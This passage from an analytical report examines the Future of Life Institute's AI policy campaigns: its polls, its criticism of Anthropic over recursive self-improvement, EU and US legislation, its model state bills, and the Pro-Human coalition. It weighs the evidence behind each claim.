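That margin does not cover the effect of the wording. Before answering questions on benefits and risks, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI". It said that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits. Some explanation was unavoidable because most people know little about the subject, but the results show what Americans think after reading this description.

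Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this figure into 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% supported development, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from FLI.

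Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", which gave Max Tegmark the most quotable line of the launch, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes people whose answers were ambiguous or gave no clear view, and about 11% who were content with normal business development. The poll supports the claim that Americans oppose development under current conditions by four to one, with about half of the opponents willing to accept it once it is confirmed to be safe. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also uses the 64% loosely, at one point attributing to the whole group the view that superhuman AI should wait for scientific agreement on safety, which only about half of them chose.

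Answers to other questions were more mixed. 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until companies prove that advanced AI is safe. But respondents could support several approaches, and 39% of people who use AI every day backed "unrestricted development". People who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious, which counts against the idea that only ignorance makes people afraid of AI. Among the highest scorers on a test of this knowledge, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers.

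### Recursive self-improvement and Anthropic

In 2026, FLI turned to a more immediate target, recursive self-improvement, prompted by a 4 June blog post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and its researcher Marina Favaro. They reported that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors. In the words quoted by heise online's *Skynet scenario*, they favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. This is more guarded than Fortune's description of the post as urging an industry-wide pause. According to Verdict, they also said that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a pause without countries such as China might not work.

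FLI welcomed the post as an echo of its 2023 letter. Anthony Aguirre said it "should give everyone hope" and offered to work with anyone who agreed. By September, FLI wanted governments to impose limits. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre said that every country must immediately halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also wanted licences for AI companies and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Four days later Mark Brakel, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (2026), asked countries to press companies to "limit" recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. This is weaker than a halt, but Brakel also addressed Anthropic's point about verification by asking governments to invest in hardware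 that could help the US and China check each other's compliance.

The friendly tone towards Anthropic ended on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark called it "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on this issue. He accused it of having "two faces", warning the public while boasting to investors.

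FLI contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its conduct. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In an investor presentation that leaked in 2023, Anthropic advertised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". The company disclosed in its 2026 share filing that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that Anthropic's safety policy defines as dramatic. FLI adds that Anthropic dropped promises to pause, and that METR, an independent evaluator, found evidence that AI had nearly doubled the pace of the company's development work.

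This is good evidence that Anthropic is speeding up a process it calls dangerous. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is two-faced, because most of it comes from documents that Anthropic published itself. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is the worst offender, since FLI offers no comparable figures for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. FLI's own AI Safety Index had ranked Anthropic first that July, and three of its rivals had also retreated from promises to pause. FLI opens by saying that "Experts agree" the race will quickly produce uncontrollable systems, but it cites no survey of experts.

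Anthropic has long defended itself by arguing that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have companies that care about safety at the front. Its June post is consistent with this, because a company that stops alone slows only itself. Aguirre answers that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Such laws would address the objection, but Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it stopped before they existed.

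FLI was publicising *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety had organised. Tegmark and Aguirre signed it, along with David Krueger, a member of the panel for the Index. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible also signed. The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

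FLI's quotation from this text does not match the statement's own site. In FLI's version, the signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and resist a "reckless bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase is on the site, where the signatories call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The difference is one of substance as well as wording, because the site's text contains no demand to curb the company's political influence. Constantin's report of the ending agrees with the site. The site is the better source for what the signatories endorsed.

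## Positions on laws: the EU AI Act, US bills and the 2026 coalition campaign

FLI was working on binding rules for AI almost three years before it asked companies to pause. In June 2020, while the European Commission was preparing what became the EU AI Act, FLI published its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) with over 120 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories urged the Commission to consider AI "not just as it is now" but in the forms it was likely to take, and to resist industry groups that wanted weaker rules. The letter contains no specific proposals, but FLI made some in its *Additional Comments on European Commision White Paper on AI* (2020), such as periodic safety checks on systems that keep learning. A single approval is not enough for these systems because their behavior may change afterward.

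The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a hostile reply. Atkinson (2020), in *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls*, argued that when a technology benefits society and its risks are modest and reversible, governments should remove obstacles to it and add safeguards where necessary. FLI could accept that principle and still want strict rules, because it doubts that the risks of advanced AI are modest or reversible.

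### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and carried heavy duties, while a spam filter carried almost none. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, so it has no single intended use. Its developer could therefore avoid the heavy duties, which would fall instead on any company that used the model to build a hiring tool.

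FLI wanted developers of general-purpose AI to have duties before and after a model reaches the market. FLI (2022) cited a model in which researchers had found anti-Muslim bias. Such bias could spread to news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies would discover it only by experimenting with the model. FLI added that European companies were building on mainly American models whose risks they could not fully understand. Max Tegmark testified on the subject in the European Parliament in March 2022.

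Some of the European companies that FLI's argument was meant to help did not want the rules. In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, companies complained that Parliament's version of the Act would heavily regulate foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, "regardless of their use cases". They said the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness without dealing effectively with the risks.

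In its 2024 position on AI, FLI takes credit for a "successful push" to include foundation models in the EU AI Act. The final Act does cover them, and the history of the negotiations partly supports FLI's claim. FLI was among those who raised the issue early, and EU member states took it up before ChatGPT made it famous. They worked on rules for general-purpose AI during 2022 and agreed on their version that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

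The stricter rules are harder to credit to FLI. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, when chatbots were already front-page news. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, but Parliament's negotiators held out for them. The December 2023 compromise set basic requirements for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Dutch organisation ALLAI also worked on the Act's scope, and FLI's 2022 paper cites its analysis. FLI probably helped, but the public record does not show that its push decided the outcome.

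FLI has since turned to enforcement, commenting on the draft rules for it in April 2026, according to its list of policy papers. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI took effect that August.

### State bills and federal preemption

In October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice published an open letter to US policymakers, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. According to FLI's list of open letters, it calls for three policies to address current and future harms. The title suggests licensing, which would require companies to get official permission for certain AI systems. FLI also asked for licensing in its 2024 position, along with audits, oversight and liability. The letter's subtitle refers to "both present harms and emerging threats", which answers critics of the 2023 pause letter who had accused FLI of neglecting present harms.

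Congress passed no licensing law, and the main contests moved to the states. California's SB 1047 would have required any company that spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow a safety protocol, according to *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi. FLI supported the bill and says on its campaign page that thousands of people posted their stories and signed open letters supporting it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

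Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wrote, as GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported, that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom objected to judging a model's danger by its size and wanted rules for high-risk uses instead. Two years earlier in Brussels, FLI had argued against relying on intended use. Size is a crude measure of danger, but rules that apply only to particular uses may come too late if the model itself can help someone make a weapon.

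Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, said the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying against the bill was that the companies wanted to be "accountable to no one". Another reasonable interpretation was that they shared the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's view that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's AI startup had raised $230 million, which gave Li a financial interest but does not make the argument wrong.

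The next year New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required the largest developers to have safety plans. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* argued that the act would add to a patchwork of state laws, punish developers for other people's crimes and compel speech. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, said that nobody could assess the risks of an indefinite range of later uses. This is a serious problem for open models, because developers lose control of them on release.

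Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after lobbyists won changes bringing it closer to SB 53, the milder law California adopted after the veto. Willkie (2025), a law firm, had reported maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* gives $3 million for repeat violations. Companies must also report suspected safety incidents, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described a new state office to oversee the companies. The changes made the law weaker, but two large states now have similar rules, which undercuts the objection that state laws create a patchwork.

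FLI has fought hardest against federal preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. FLI released a video advertisement against the moratorium, and its lobbyist Jason Van Beek said that a Washington nail salon would have more rules to follow than the AI companies.

Opponents and supporters disagreed about what the moratorium would block. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, written by opponents of such a measure, warned that it would stop even lawsuits for fraud and wrongful death. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* replied that Congress had exempted "generally applicable" laws, which would include most laws on fraud. Even with that exemption, states could not have enforced most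 AI-specific laws, such as SB 53.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In its newsletter, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), FLI presented the vote as a striking show of unity. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralise authority over AI.

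The push for preemption resumed in November 2025, when congressional leaders tried and failed to add it to a defence bill. In an executive order on 11 December, President Trump told federal agencies to identify and challenge burdensome state laws and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes*. The White House again asked Congress for preemption in March 2026. In *Statement*, Jones (2026) wrote for FLI that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech", which is false because the Reason Foundation supports it. FLI's official position in the same document is narrower. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, objects to preemption "without meaningful guardrails", so FLI could accept a strong federal law that replaced the state ones.

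### The model bills of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 FLI published two model bills for states to adopt. FLI's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) covers any chatbot open to the general public. A company could not release one until an independent evaluator had certified that it met state standards on five kinds of harm to minors, including suicidal thoughts and financial exploitation. The state would assign evaluators and pay them from a fund, so they would have less reason to please the companies they test.

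Companies could not train models on minors' conversations, use anyone's conversations to target advertising, or optimise chatbots for minors to be agreeable or to prolong conversations. They would be liable for any actual injury a chatbot caused, even if they had taken all reasonable care. The suggested minimum penalty for a violation that harms a minor is $50,000.

ITIF agrees with FLI that chatbots need safeguards for children who express suicidal thoughts. But ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes bans on targeted advertising and tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. It also opposes age checks for all users, which FLI's bill does not require. Under the bill, a company must treat a user as a minor mainly when the user states an age, birthday or school year, so a child who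 mentions none of these would miss some of the protections.

The bill's timetable does not work as written. A state agency would have 180 days to publish the safety standards, but chatbots already on the market would have to be evaluated within three months, possibly before those standards existed. A company would also need a new evaluation after any substantive change to its safety filters, which could delay urgent fixes.

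*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises FLI's second bill, which would classify the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as products. People could then sue over a defective model much as they sue over a defective car. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model properly and given people the means to control it. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to business customers.

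The bill also states that a model is not a legal person, and a company could not defend itself by saying that its AI "acted on its own". Without this rule, a company might try to blame a machine that has no money to pay damages. FLI's summary is inconsistent about who else could be liable. FLI assures startups and ordinary software developers that only developers of the most powerful models are liable, but then says that courts can also hold distributors and deployers liable.

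### The pro-human coalition

Many of these proposals come from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI launched on 4 March. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report from The Verge republished by the Institute for Family Studies, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else would be there. They included union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics.

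The declaration has 33 principles. The first group repeats the 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also says that people must be able to shut down powerful AI and that nobody should design AI to improve itself autonomously. Other principles oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, call for testing chatbots "like drugs", and say that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

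Under the principle on personhood, governments must not grant personhood to AI, and companies should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second requirement implies that a future system might deserve personhood, but governments would still have to deny it.

Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the main backers:

- **Unions:** the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA
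- **Religious figures and groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals
- **Conservatives:** the Institute for Family Studies, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- **Progressives:** Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Ralph Nader

The range of signatories is unusually wide, but they endorse only the "spirit" of the principles. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition need more work. The list is therefore weak evidence that these groups would support the same bill. The longer list of organisations also contains several duplicates and one entry that reads "Self".

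The declaration's emphasis on children, jobs and family makes political sense. Research by the Seismic Foundation, which also endorsed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The declaration lets FLI campaign on the worries the public ranks higher while keeping the prohibition on superintelligence in its programme.

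FLI had begun advertising a month earlier. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced a campaign of up to $8 million, "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million and said the ads aimed to persuade state lawmakers. All five states had Senate elections that November.

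FLI found an ally in Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who was already resisting Trump's attempt to limit state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026). They are working together on counsellor training and a public reporting form. Hardin (2026), in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*, says the training will cover distress and dependency linked to chatbots, and that officials will use the reports to inform new laws. The form could reveal problems that companies miss, but it can't show how common they are or whether a chatbot caused them. FLI is also helping to design the form, which could provide evidence for laws it already wants.

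FLI later brought the coalition to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting that FLI says drew more than 650 leaders and advocates.

### The February poll

FLI tested the declaration's ideas in an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that respondents read pairs of opposing statements and chose the one they preferred.

| Subject | Chose the pro-human statement | Chose the opposing statement |
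|---|---|---|
| Overall approach to AI | 80% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Company accountability | 72% | 15% |

In the pair on the overall approach, Statement A described AI that serves people and does not replace them. It also included human control, limits on concentrated power, strong privacy rights, protection for children and relationships, and accountability for companies whose AI does harm. Under Statement B, AI advances quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

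Statement A combines several popular goals and mentions no drawbacks. The only benefit in Statement B is speed, although a supporter of fast development would probably also mention new medicines or competition with China. People who care about privacy and children but dislike regulation would have good reason to choose A. The result shows that few voters want AI companies left largely alone, but not how many would support a particular law. FLI nevertheless calls the result "a clear public mandate".

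On another question, relevant to FLI's campaign against recursive self-improvement, 76% agreed that companies must not design AI to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Someone worried only about the weapons would probably agree, so the result is weak evidence of support for a ban on self-improvement alone.

Statement A had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's. The poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, probably because the answers were weighted to match the 2024 electorate. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people, which is enough to establish a lead of 70 points.

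FLI's launch release misreports some of the poll results. The release gives 83% support for the most popular principle and 77% for the second. In the poll report, 85% agree that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI, and two other principles have 83% support.

### The midterm elections

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money without proving their pro-human credentials. He named no candidate or race in the statement and cited no survey.

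Election results can show whether candidates who promised to regulate AI won, and whether they did better than others in their party, but only with a full list of such candidates made before the results were known. Even then, their victories might have had other causes. Democrats won the midterms, in which the president's party usually loses ground, so a Democrat who favoured AI regulation could have won even if the issue changed no votes.

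Some candidates who favoured regulation also benefited from an AI company's money, so campaign funding divides the candidates less neatly than Kleinman suggests. WYSU (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws without adequate safeguards. Political committees linked to the group had by then spent $16.6 million on congressional races in states including North Carolina, Texas and Utah. To show that voters were punishing Silicon Valley, FLI would need surveys asking them how much AI mattered to their choice.
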